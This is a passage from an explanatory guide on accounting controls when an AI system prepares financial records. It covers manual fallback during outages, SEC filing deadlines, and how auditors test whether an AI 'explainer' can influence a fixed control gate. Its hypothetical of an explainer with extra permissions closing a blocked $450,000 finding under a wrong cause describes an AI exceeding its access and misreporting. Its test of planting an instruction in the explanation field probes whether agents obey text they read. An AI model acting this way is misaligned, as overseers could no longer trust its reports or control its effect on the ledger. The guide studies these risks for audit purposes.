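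Ten hours of overtime per person would cover the 60-hour gap, although tired people make more mistakes. Two borrowed accountants would also cover it if they already have logins and know the accounts. Neither measure is enough once review time is included, so the controller should decide which work takes priority before the system fails.

Staff should first do the reconciliations that blocking rules depend on, since the consolidation can't happen without them. Cash and other large balances come next, along with accounts where staff have confirmed errors in earlier quarters. Accounts with small, stable balances can wait.

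Ranking accounts by balance can miss large errors, though. An asset account with a balance of $20,000 can't overstate the company's assets by more than $20,000, but an account for unpaid bills with the same balance could be missing a $2 million bill, because the balance includes only what someone has recorded. Staff should rank accounts that might be incomplete higher than their balances alone would place them, and should also reconcile a few randomly chosen accounts from the bottom of the list.

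If reconciliations are still open when the accounts are due, the controller can't mark them as done. Any reconciliation required by a binding control needs an authorised exception, and the company has to consider whether the missing work amounts to a material weakness.

### Keeping the skill

The 20 minutes per account in this calculation is a guess. The company could measure the actual time in a rehearsal during a quiet month, with each of the six accountants reconciling ten accounts by hand. This would take about 20 hours in total. If the average turned out to be 30 minutes, the shortfall would be 210 hours instead of 60.

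The rehearsal should use the actual backup screens, spreadsheets and logins. An employee who practised on Citigroup's backup screen with a test payment would probably have encountered the 15 zeros. The rehearsal should also include a few planted errors, such as a duplicate invoice, so that the company measures accuracy as well as speed. The results can serve as audit evidence.

Accountants who only review an AI system's reconciliations practice reading finished work, but not finding the right records or deciding what to compare. New employees may never have done either. At Garner Health, four people handle the accounting and Claude generates most of it, so if the system failed, those four would have to take over everything at once.

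A company can slow this loss if staff prepare a random 5% of the reconciliations by hand every month. With 900 reconciliations, that is 45 a month, or 15 hours of work. Staff should prepare these before seeing the AI system's versions. Comparing the two versions also gives the company a regular measure of how often the system is wrong.

### Car dealers after the CDK outage

On June 19, 2024, eleven days before the end of the second quarter, a ransomware attack led CDK Global to shut down software that car dealers across the US used for sales, inventory and accounting. Communications of the ACM reported that the attack affected 15,000 dealers and cited a newspaper estimate that it had cost US dealerships more than $1 billion. CDK's customers faced the same problem as a company whose AI preparer fails near the end of a quarter, although CDK's software was not an AI system.

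Many dealers switched to manual processes such as writing up orders by hand, a spokesperson for the carmaker Stellantis said in Fortune (2024). Sonic Automotive (2024), one of the largest dealer groups, told the SEC on June 21 that the outage had disrupted systems supporting its accounting and that all its dealerships were open and using workarounds. AutoNation staff processed nearly 60,000 repair orders manually, according to MarketBeat's *AutoNation Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). The company used some off-the-shelf interim tools and had to develop others during the outage.

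Sonic Automotive estimated that the outage reduced its second-quarter pre-tax income by about $30 million. Asbury Automotive Group (2024) estimated its loss at $0.95 to $1.15 per share, and AutoNation estimated its loss at about $1.50 per share. These figures include lost sales and one-time costs, so they don't measure the cost of preparing the accounts by hand.

Even so, Sonic Automotive signed its quarterly report on August 8, 39 days after the quarter ended. Its chief executive and chief financial officer concluded that the company's disclosure controls, the procedures meant to get the right information into its SEC reports on time, were effective on June 30. They also reported no material change in internal control over financial reporting during the quarter. AutoNation reached the same conclusions in its quarterly report.

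AutoNation's experience is good evidence that a large company can lose its accounting software shortly before quarter-end and still file, but weak evidence that the handwritten records were accurate. The conclusions are management's own, and US quarterly reports don't include an auditor's opinion on controls. AutoNation also got the software's main functions back in late June, so it may have done most of its close on the restored system.

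"No material change" is surprising when thousands of transactions have moved from software to paper. The existing controls may already have covered manual records, or management may have judged the interruption too short to matter. The control sections of the two reports don't mention the manual work. A company in this position should record at the time which controls it replaced, for how long, and why it considers the change immaterial, because its officers must sign a statement about the change a few weeks later.

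### Returning to automation

Systems rarely come back all at once after a failure. SecurityWeek reported that when AutoNation had restored most of its systems, connections that helped automate ordering, scheduling, payments and reporting were still limited or unavailable. A finance department should therefore move functions back to the system one at a time and keep the manual procedure for the rest. If the invoice feed is still down, a restored AI system will reconcile incomplete ledgers without showing an error.

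Staff also have to enter the paper records. If each of AutoNation's 60,000 repair orders had taken three minutes to type in, the total would have been 3,000 hours. If the paper forms have printed serial numbers, a gap in the numbers reveals a lost form. A control total for each batch catches typing errors.

Before the AI system is allowed to post again, it should pass the known cases and then process the frozen data. Staff compare its results with their own. Suppose they completed 720 reconciliations by hand and the system disagrees on nine. Someone has to examine those nine without assuming that either result is right, and the manual figure stays in the accounts until the answer is clear. Agreement on the other 711 is reassuring but doesn't prove them correct, since staff and the system could have used the same wrong exchange rate.

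The system can then prepare the 180 that nobody reached, and these go through the gate as usual. The person who declared the switch to manual work also declares its end, and staff lock their manual entries so that the system can't post them again.

### Filing deadlines and the pressure to go around the gate

US deadlines leave little room for a long outage. The SEC gives large accelerated filers, broadly companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, 60 days after their fiscal year ends to file an annual report. Accelerated filers have 75 days and other companies have 90. For quarterly reports, both accelerated groups have 40 days and other companies have 45. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would redraw these categories and could give some companies more time, but companies should plan for the current deadlines until it takes effect.

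A company that can't file on time without unreasonable effort or expense can submit a notice called Form 12b-25. The notice is due within one business day after the deadline and must explain the delay. The company then has 15 more calendar days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one, and the SEC treats a report filed within that time as on time. The company must also state on the form whether it expects its results to differ significantly from the year before, so finance staff still need some reliable preliminary figures. A company whose only problem is submitting the file to EDGAR uses separate SEC procedures instead of this notice.

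In the capacity example, the six accountants could finish 60 hours of remaining work in a day and a quarter, so even the five-day extension would be enough. A shortfall of 210 hours would take them more than four working days, so the extension might be too short if it includes a weekend.

A late notice is embarrassing, and executives may worry about the share price or the company's lenders, so someone will probably suggest a way around the gate. Staff could load a spreadsheet directly into the consolidation program, raise the tolerance for a week, or temporarily give an accountant administrator rights. These workarounds get the accounts out on time but remove the control that checks whether they are correct.

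The consolidation program should accept manual figures only through the gate, and emergency access should require two people, expire within hours and notify internal audit. It also helps to set a date for deciding whether to prepare a notice. Three working days before the deadline, the chief financial officer and the chair of the audit committee could compare the remaining hours of work with the hours available and make that decision. They would still have time to explain it, and it wouldn't be left to the accountant with the last unfinished reconciliation.

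The manual check that replaces a failed gate must be as strict as the gate. If it were easier to pass, an employee who wanted to submit a false figure would have a reason to make the gate fail. The company should therefore investigate the cause of every gate outage during a close, starting with the items that staff approved by hand while the gate was down.

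## How auditors test the separation

Managers may wrongly believe that the model can't change the gate's result, because a developer may have linked two programs without telling them. An auditor therefore needs evidence from the software and its records as well as from managers. AS 2201 doesn't mention AI explanations, so auditors have to apply its general rules on controls.

### What the standards require

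Auditors who give an opinion on a company's ICFR under the PCAOB's rules must follow AS 2201. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change one planning paragraph and add a paragraph at the end, but they don't change the requirements for testing controls.

The standard ranks four ways of testing a control by the evidence they usually produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff (inquiry), watching them work (observation), inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again (re-performance). Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. If the head of finance systems says that the explainer has read-only access, the auditor should at least look at the permissions. A stronger test would be to log in to a test copy with the explainer's account and try to close a finding.

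*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's binding general standard on audit evidence, treats information from the company as more reliable when the controls over that information work, including IT general controls. A decision record that any administrator can edit is therefore weak evidence. Collecting more of these records doesn't help, because under the standard more evidence can't make up for poor quality.

AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the relevant IT general controls are effective. In later years the auditor may also use "benchmarking", which means relying on the program without repeating the last test. To do this, the auditor must confirm that the program hasn't changed since that test, and the controls over access, program changes and computer operations must still work. An unchanged program can still give a wrong answer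 if the tables or settings it uses are wrong. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The intercompany check depends on the exchange rate and the tolerance.

Benchmarking works well for a fixed gate but not for a language model, because the model's supplier may replace it at any time. Keeping the two separate therefore probably saves audit work. If the explainer could affect the gate's result, the auditor might also need evidence about the supplier's controls over the model.

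Many auditors outside the US follow the International Standards on Auditing, which are binding where national law or regulators have adopted them. ISA 315, the standard on assessing risk, requires auditors to identify the IT systems that create risks for the accounts and the general IT controls that address those risks. Auditors must evaluate the design of these controls and check that the company has put them in place, by doing more than asking staff. A separate standard, ISA 330, covers tests of whether controls worked during the year. The board that issues the standards proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards in August 2026, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026).

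### Advice on generative AI

The most relevant guidance is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* by Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), which COSO published in February 2026. The paper is advisory, but a company that assesses its controls under COSO's framework may find it hard to ignore.

Emett and colleagues suggest "segregating GenAI assistance from authoritative decisioning" in areas of significant impact, to protect against undue reliance on the model. They say a company relies on AI in a control if the AI matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves them from its output alone, but not if the AI only suggests matches and a person repeats the matching on some or all of the items.

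When a company relies on an AI explanation, an auditor needs more evidence, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. Using an explanation only to help an accountant find the right documents does not count as reliance. If a reviewer clears a finding using only the explanation, the company is relying on it, even if company policy describes the text as unconfirmed.

The paper doesn't recommend strict separation everywhere. In one of its examples, an AI agent posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence is above a validated threshold and no policy exception applies, so the model's score affects the ledger. As safeguards, several people must approve any change to the threshold, and sampling and monitoring follow. This could be reasonable for small, routine matches, but a company that uses this design can't claim that its model has no influence over posting.

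Emett and colleagues also suggest that the definition of a control failure may have to change for systems that give variable answers, with acceptable ranges for several measures instead of one pass or fail. Ranges make sense for the accuracy of explanations, since a company might accept that 10% of suggested causes are wrong if accountants always check them. They make less sense for separation, because a single route from the explanation to the ledger can let a bad figure through.

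The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published an advisory practice aid in October 2026. According to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026), the aid tells auditors to determine early how far a company relies on AI in its reporting, directly or through other business functions. It also covers how AI differs from standard automation and how that may affect the auditor's risk assessment. In the financial close, an auditor would assess the gate as automation and the explainer as AI, then examine every connection between them. The AICPA plans to add more detail on assessing misstatement risk and on audit evidence, the topics most relevant here.

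Other guidance concerns the AI tools that auditors themselves use. The international board published the first part of a series on these tools in November 2026. Grant Thornton Malta describes it as non-authoritative. CalCPA, an association of accountants in California, notes that existing standards still largely govern them. An auditor who asks a language model to review the company's permissions remains responsible for the conclusion.

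### Seven tests, in order

The following programme combines the general requirements with tests for this risk. The order of the steps matters because auditors use the results of each one to decide where to look in the next.

| Test | Evidence | Pass | Failure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the paths | Access lists, scheduled jobs, read logs | Every path from the explanation ends at a screen, an archive or a person | A program that affects the gate or ledger uses the text | Links that developers add later |
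| Inspect permissions and rule changes | Settings and change logs for the whole year | The explainer could write only to its own field, and every rule change had approval | An extra permission, even for a day, or an unapproved change | Whether the approved rules are good ones |
| Recompute past decisions | Decision records, sealed ledgers, consolidation logs | All results match, and no blocked item went through without an exception | A mismatch, a missing record or an unexplained release | Whether the ledger balances were right |
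| Plant known errors | Results from a test copy | The gate gives the expected result every time | A bad figure passes or a good one fails | Errors that nobody thought of |
| Replace the explanations | Two or more runs on identical data | Decisions and ledgers stay the same | Any change that the text caused | The effect of other texts, or of any text on people |
| Sample authorised exceptions | Exception records and outside documents | Independent evidence supports each approval | The approver relied on the explanation or ignored contrary evidence | What the approver was thinking |
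| Examine a fallback rehearsal | Work logs, planted errors, gate records | Staff find the errors and send every figure through the gate | Staff miss errors or go around the gate | How staff would behave in a real outage |

AS 2201 allows an external auditor to use work by internal auditors and other company staff, depending on their competence, their objectivity and the risk associated with the control. The developers who built the explainer may be the most competent people to help map its connections, but they aren't objective about it, so someone else should check their work.

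### Mapping every path to the ledger

The auditor starts with a walkthrough, which means following one item through the company's process with the same documents and software that staff use. The $450,000 difference is a good item to follow, from A's two postings through the gate, the decision record and the accountant's screen to the consolidated accounts.

The auditor then starts again from the explanation field and lists every program or account that can read it, what each can write to, what reads that output, and so on until each path ends. Suppose six programs can read the field: the accountant's screen, a search tool, an archive, a weekly email, a spreadsheet export and a management dashboard. The first three only display or store the text. The email and the spreadsheet go to people, so the auditor marks those paths for later tests of human decisions. The dashboard turns a finding green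 when the text contains "resolved", and the consolidation program reads the dashboard's colours, so the auditor records that path as a failure even if it has never released a figure.

The map is only useful if it is complete. AS 1105 requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or the controls over it, before they rely on it. The auditor can compare the map's list of readers with a month of database logs that includes a quarter-end. If the logs show a reader that is not on the list, the map is incomplete. A month of logs could miss a program that runs only once a year, so the auditor should also inspect the list of scheduled jobs.

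### Permissions and rule changes

The explainer's permissions on the day of the audit may differ from those it had on the night of the close. On December 30, an administrator could have given the explainer the right to close findings, then removed it on January 3. The auditor therefore needs the access log for the whole year, including any rights the explainer's account received through group membership. The auditor should also search the explainer's settings for passwords or keys to other accounts.

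For rule changes, it is better to start from the versions that actually ran and trace each change back to an approval. An auditor who instead picks ten approved change requests and confirms that each one was installed could miss an eleventh change that has no request. If the system's logs show 14 changes to rules or tolerances during the year and the company has approvals for 12, the other two are failures until someone can account for them.

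For each approved change, the auditor checks who wrote, tested and released it, and reads the stated reason. If an analyst justified a higher tolerance with "95% of these differences were timing", the auditor should ask whether people confirmed those causes from records or only copied the model's explanations.

If anyone could change the gate's program without approval, a test of the current version is poor evidence about the version that ran in June. The auditor would also lose the basis for treating the automated control as lower risk.

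### Recomputing past decisions

Suppose the gate makes 900 decisions each quarter, or 3,600 a year. An auditor repeating them by hand would choose a sample, but a computer can repeat them all in a few minutes. Under AS 1105, testing every item may be appropriate when, for example, the procedure can be automated and applied to all of them.

Auditors can test the separation in two ways. They can run the company's stored program on the stored inputs to check whether anyone has altered a result. They can also write a new version of the rule from the company's written policy and run it on the same inputs, which also checks whether the program follows the policy. The intercompany rule has only six lines, so the auditor can easily do both. The auditor should also compare the stored balances with the sealed copy of the ledgers, since a program can correctly process the wrong input.

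Matching results don't prove that the gate's decisions had any effect. If the explainer closed the $450,000 finding after the gate had blocked it, the decision record would correctly contain "block", and the recomputed result would match. The auditor can find this flaw only by comparing the decisions with what happened next. Every consolidation in the log should have either an "allow" for each required check or an authorised exception. If 3,599 decisions agree with the log but one blocked pair went into the group accounts anyway, the auditor has to find out how.

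### Planting known errors

Past decisions cover only the situations that arose during the year. To cover others, the auditor feeds invented figures into a test copy of the gate. The copy must use the same program version and settings as the live system, which the auditor can confirm by comparing hashes.

| Planted case | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| A is exactly $100,000 above B | Allow | The program uses "at least" where the policy has "more than" |
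| A is $100,000.01 above B | Block | The program rounds too early |
| A is $450,000 above B | Block | The limit is too high, or the rule is switched off |
| B is $450,000 above A | Block | The program ignores negative differences |
| Both balances are missing | Block | The program treats an empty field as zero |
| The exchange rate is from the day before | Block | The program doesn't check dates |

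The case in which B is larger resembles an example in AS 2201, where a control that relies on a file containing only positive amounts stops working when someone starts posting negative ones. Similarly, a check that subtracts B from A without taking the absolute value could work for years if A always had the larger balance.

The auditor should also plant an error that the rule can't catch, such as an invoice that both companies record twice. The gate should allow the consolidation, and the auditor then tests whichever other control is meant to find the error.

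Auditors should also test the gate with correct figures, to check that it doesn't block them. In an illustrative case from Emett and colleagues, a wrong currency setting made an AI reconciliation system flag many intercompany matches as exceptions, which delayed the close by two days. A gate with a similar fault would fail safely, but staff might start to approve exceptions without reading them.

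### Replacing the explanation

In the text-replacement test, auditors check non-interference directly by changing the explanation and seeing whether anything else changes. Neither AS 2201 nor COSO's guidance describes this test, but it is a form of re-performance, the strongest of the four kinds of evidence.

The auditor restores a copy of the system as it was just before the close, disconnects the model, and supplies the explanations from a file. A script performs the same staff actions in every run, so people's reactions to the text can't affect the outcome.

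The first two runs should use the original explanations. If their results differ, something other than the text is varying, such as a live feed of exchange rates, and the auditor has to fix that before going on. Each later run changes only the explanations:

| Replacement text | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A program treats an empty field as "no problem found" |
| The opposite cause | A program sorts or closes findings by cause |
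| "Resolved, no action needed" | A program searches the text for keywords |
| "Severity: low" | A program copies values out of the text |
| An instruction to close the finding | Another AI agent reads the field and can act on it |
| Text full of commas, quotation marks and line breaks | An exported file shifts its columns |

For the $450,000 finding, the original explanation is "goods in transit" and the contrary one is "A posted the invoice twice". The contrary explanation is true, but the gate must still block the consolidation because the ledgers haven't changed.

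After each run, the auditor compares the gate's decisions, the severity and status of each finding, the order of the queue, the list of exceptions, the journal entries and the consolidated totals. The explanation field will differ, and the time stamps may too. The auditor must account for any other difference, even one that seems harmless, such as a finding moving from 3rd to 55th in the queue.

When a test finds no faults, the auditor can check that it is able to detect one by having a developer add a fault to the test copy. For example, the developer could add a rule that closes any finding whose explanation contains "resolved". If the comparison then shows no change, it is using the wrong data.

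Invented explanations that target particular faults are better at finding rare triggers than real explanations from past quarters. The map of paths shows which faults are possible. If one real explanation in 200 contains the word "resolved", a random selection of 60 will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%, so the auditor would miss the dashboard fault about three times in four.

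If the map is complete and contains no path from the explanation to the gate or ledger, a few well-chosen texts are enough to confirm that the two are separate. Under AS 2201, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year. Using new texts each year would prevent developers from blocking only the phrases they expect.

### Authorised exceptions and sample sizes

The replacement test does not cover decisions made by people, so the auditor examines those separately. The auditor should compile the list of authorised exceptions from the gate's records, selecting every item that the gate allowed despite a failed rule. A list compiled from approval forms would miss any exception that had no form.

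The Center for Audit Quality says that checking whether someone signed off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the control worked. So for an exception about goods in transit, the auditor also gets the delivery record from the carrier and compares it with the copy in the file. Under AS 1105, when a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must understand how the company obtained and handled it. The auditor must also either check whether the company changed the information or test the controls that would prevent changes.

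The auditor then compares the approver's reason with the explanation the approver saw. Nearly identical wording suggests copying, particularly if the approver opened the delivery record afterwards or not at all. This is a good reason to interview the approver, but it isn't proof, since two people can describe a late delivery in the same words.

The same tests apply to the reasons that reviewers accept under explainable rules, which are usually far more numerous. Suppose reviewers accepted 700 reasons in a year. The auditor chooses 25 at random and finds no failures. The calculation is the one used earlier for testing a model, solved here for the highest failure rate p that a clean sample of n items can't rule out at 95% confidence:

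p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25, p is 11.3%, so up to 79 of the 700 acceptances could still be bad. For n = 60, p is 4.9%, or about 34 acceptances. A single failure raises both limits considerably:

| Items tested | Possible failure rate with no failures | Possible failure rate with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. They also assume that the auditor chose items at random from a large number. If the auditor picks the largest exceptions, or all those that senior executives approved, AS 1105 doesn't allow the auditor to apply the results to the remaining items. Targeted tests are still worthwhile because those items carry the most risk, but the auditor also needs to test a random sample.

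The formula overstates the uncertainty when there are few items. Suppose the group granted 40 authorised exceptions and the auditor tested 25 without a failure. If three of the 40 were bad, the chance of missing all three would be 4.6%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that at most two are bad. Two bad exceptions could still be large, and testing the remaining 15 would show whether there are any.

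A fixed rule needs only one test per scenario, provided that the program and its settings stayed the same and the IT general controls worked. Once the gate has blocked a $450,000 difference, running the same figures another 59 times adds almost no evidence. AS 2201 doesn't set this number. It follows from how fixed programs behave, and many auditors use it. An auditor therefore learns more about the intercompany rule from the six planted cases above than from 60 random past decisions, most of which would be ordinary differences far below the limit.

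Auditors also treat a reviewer's mistake differently from a fixed gate's. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations, so a reviewer who makes one mistake in 60 might still be good enough. If a fixed gate gives one wrong answer, it will repeat the error whenever the same conditions recur, so the auditor has to find the cause before relying on any of its other results.

### Examining a fallback rehearsal

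The auditor can inspect the records from a rehearsal of the manual procedure. These records should include the time of the switch, the frozen copy of the ledgers, the hours each person worked, and the errors the organisers planted. The auditor checks that the manual figures went through the gate and that the AI system's permission to post was off while staff were working.

Suppose staff found eight of ten planted errors and the gate blocked a ninth. The tenth, a missing supplier invoice, got through. The controls caught 90% of the errors, but the auditor should look at the one they missed, because an unrecorded invoice could be for any amount.

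Watching the rehearsal in person adds some evidence, but AS 1105 notes that observation covers only the moment when it takes place and that people may act differently when watched. Staff who know an auditor is in the room will probably not load a spreadsheet directly into the consolidation program.

If the company had an outage during the year, records from the outage are better evidence than a rehearsal, and the auditor should examine the items staff approved by hand. If it had none, an external auditor may decide that the rehearsal is outside the audit of ICFR and leave it to internal audit, because the opinion covers whether controls were effective at year-end, not whether the company could meet every future deadline.

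### How serious is the flaw?

Suppose the permission test shows that the explainer's account could close findings from July through December. At year-end, the explainer wrote "goods in transit" and closed the $450,000 finding, and the consolidation went ahead. An accountant happened to notice the repeated invoice before the filing, so the published financial statements were correct.

The flaw is at least a deficiency, because the control could no longer be relied on to prevent or detect a misstatement. It is a deficiency in design if the company's design gave the explainer this permission, and a deficiency in operation if the design allowed read-only access but an administrator granted more by mistake.

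Under AS 2201, the flaw's severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be. It does not depend on whether a misstatement actually occurred. The accountant's lucky discovery therefore doesn't make the flaw less serious. Neither does the auditor's, because an auditor's procedures are not part of the company's controls.

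The misstatement could also exceed $450,000. Suppose 12 pairs of subsidiaries had year-end differences above the tolerance, totalling $3.6 million without regard to sign. The explainer could have closed all 12 findings. Even a harmless timing difference needs a correction in one of the ledgers, so every wrongly closed finding would leave some error in the group accounts.

The auditor then looks for compensating controls, meaning other controls that would catch the same errors. To reduce the severity, such a control has to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. By the rough 5% measure of materiality, the flaw could fall into any of the three classes:

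| Pre-tax profit | Materiality | Compensating control | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.5 million | Staff recalculate every difference from the ledgers before filing and correct all those above $100,000 | Deficiency |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | The controller investigates if uncorrected differences add up to more than $500,000 | Significant deficiency |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | The controller investigates only single differences above $3 million | Material weakness |
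| $5 million | $250,000 | The controller investigates if uncorrected differences add up to more than $500,000 | Material weakness |

A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. In the second row, errors of up to $500,000 could remain, well below the $2.5 million that would be material. But software had bypassed a binding control for six months without anyone noticing, and an audit committee would presumably want to know that. An auditor could reasonably put the first row in this class too, because the definition depends on judgement rather than an amount.

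A limit on single differences can be misleading, as in the third row. All 12 differences could be below $3 million, so the controller would investigate none of them, although their total is above materiality. The review in the fourth row is the same as in the second, but it isn't precise enough for a smaller company, where a single $450,000 error would be material and would not trigger an investigation.

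The auditor also has to test the compensating control before relying on it. The control must not depend on the status that the explainer changed. If staff recalculate only the differences on the list of open findings, they will miss any that the explainer closed. The controller's total must also ignore signs, because an excess of $2 million in one pair and a shortfall of $2 million in another would otherwise add up to zero.

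Deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness even when each is less severe on its own. If the company had also installed two rule changes without approval, the auditor would have to consider them together with the explainer's permission.

If the auditor finds a material weakness, it must give an adverse opinion on ICFR, unless restrictions on the audit prevent it from giving any opinion. Investors would learn from the adverse opinion that the company's controls were not effective, even though its accounts were correct. The auditor reports significant deficiencies to the audit committee in writing. It reports lesser deficiencies to management in writing and tells the committee that it has done so.

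If internal audit had found the permission in September, the company could have removed it and run the corrected controls long enough before year-end for the external auditor to test them. The old flaw would not then by itself lead to an adverse opinion, because that opinion concerns controls at year-end. The auditor would still be unable to rely on the gate for July to September and would probably have to test more of that period's transactions directly. A company that first runs the replacement test in January can still correct its accounts, but it is too late to fix the controls it had on December 31.
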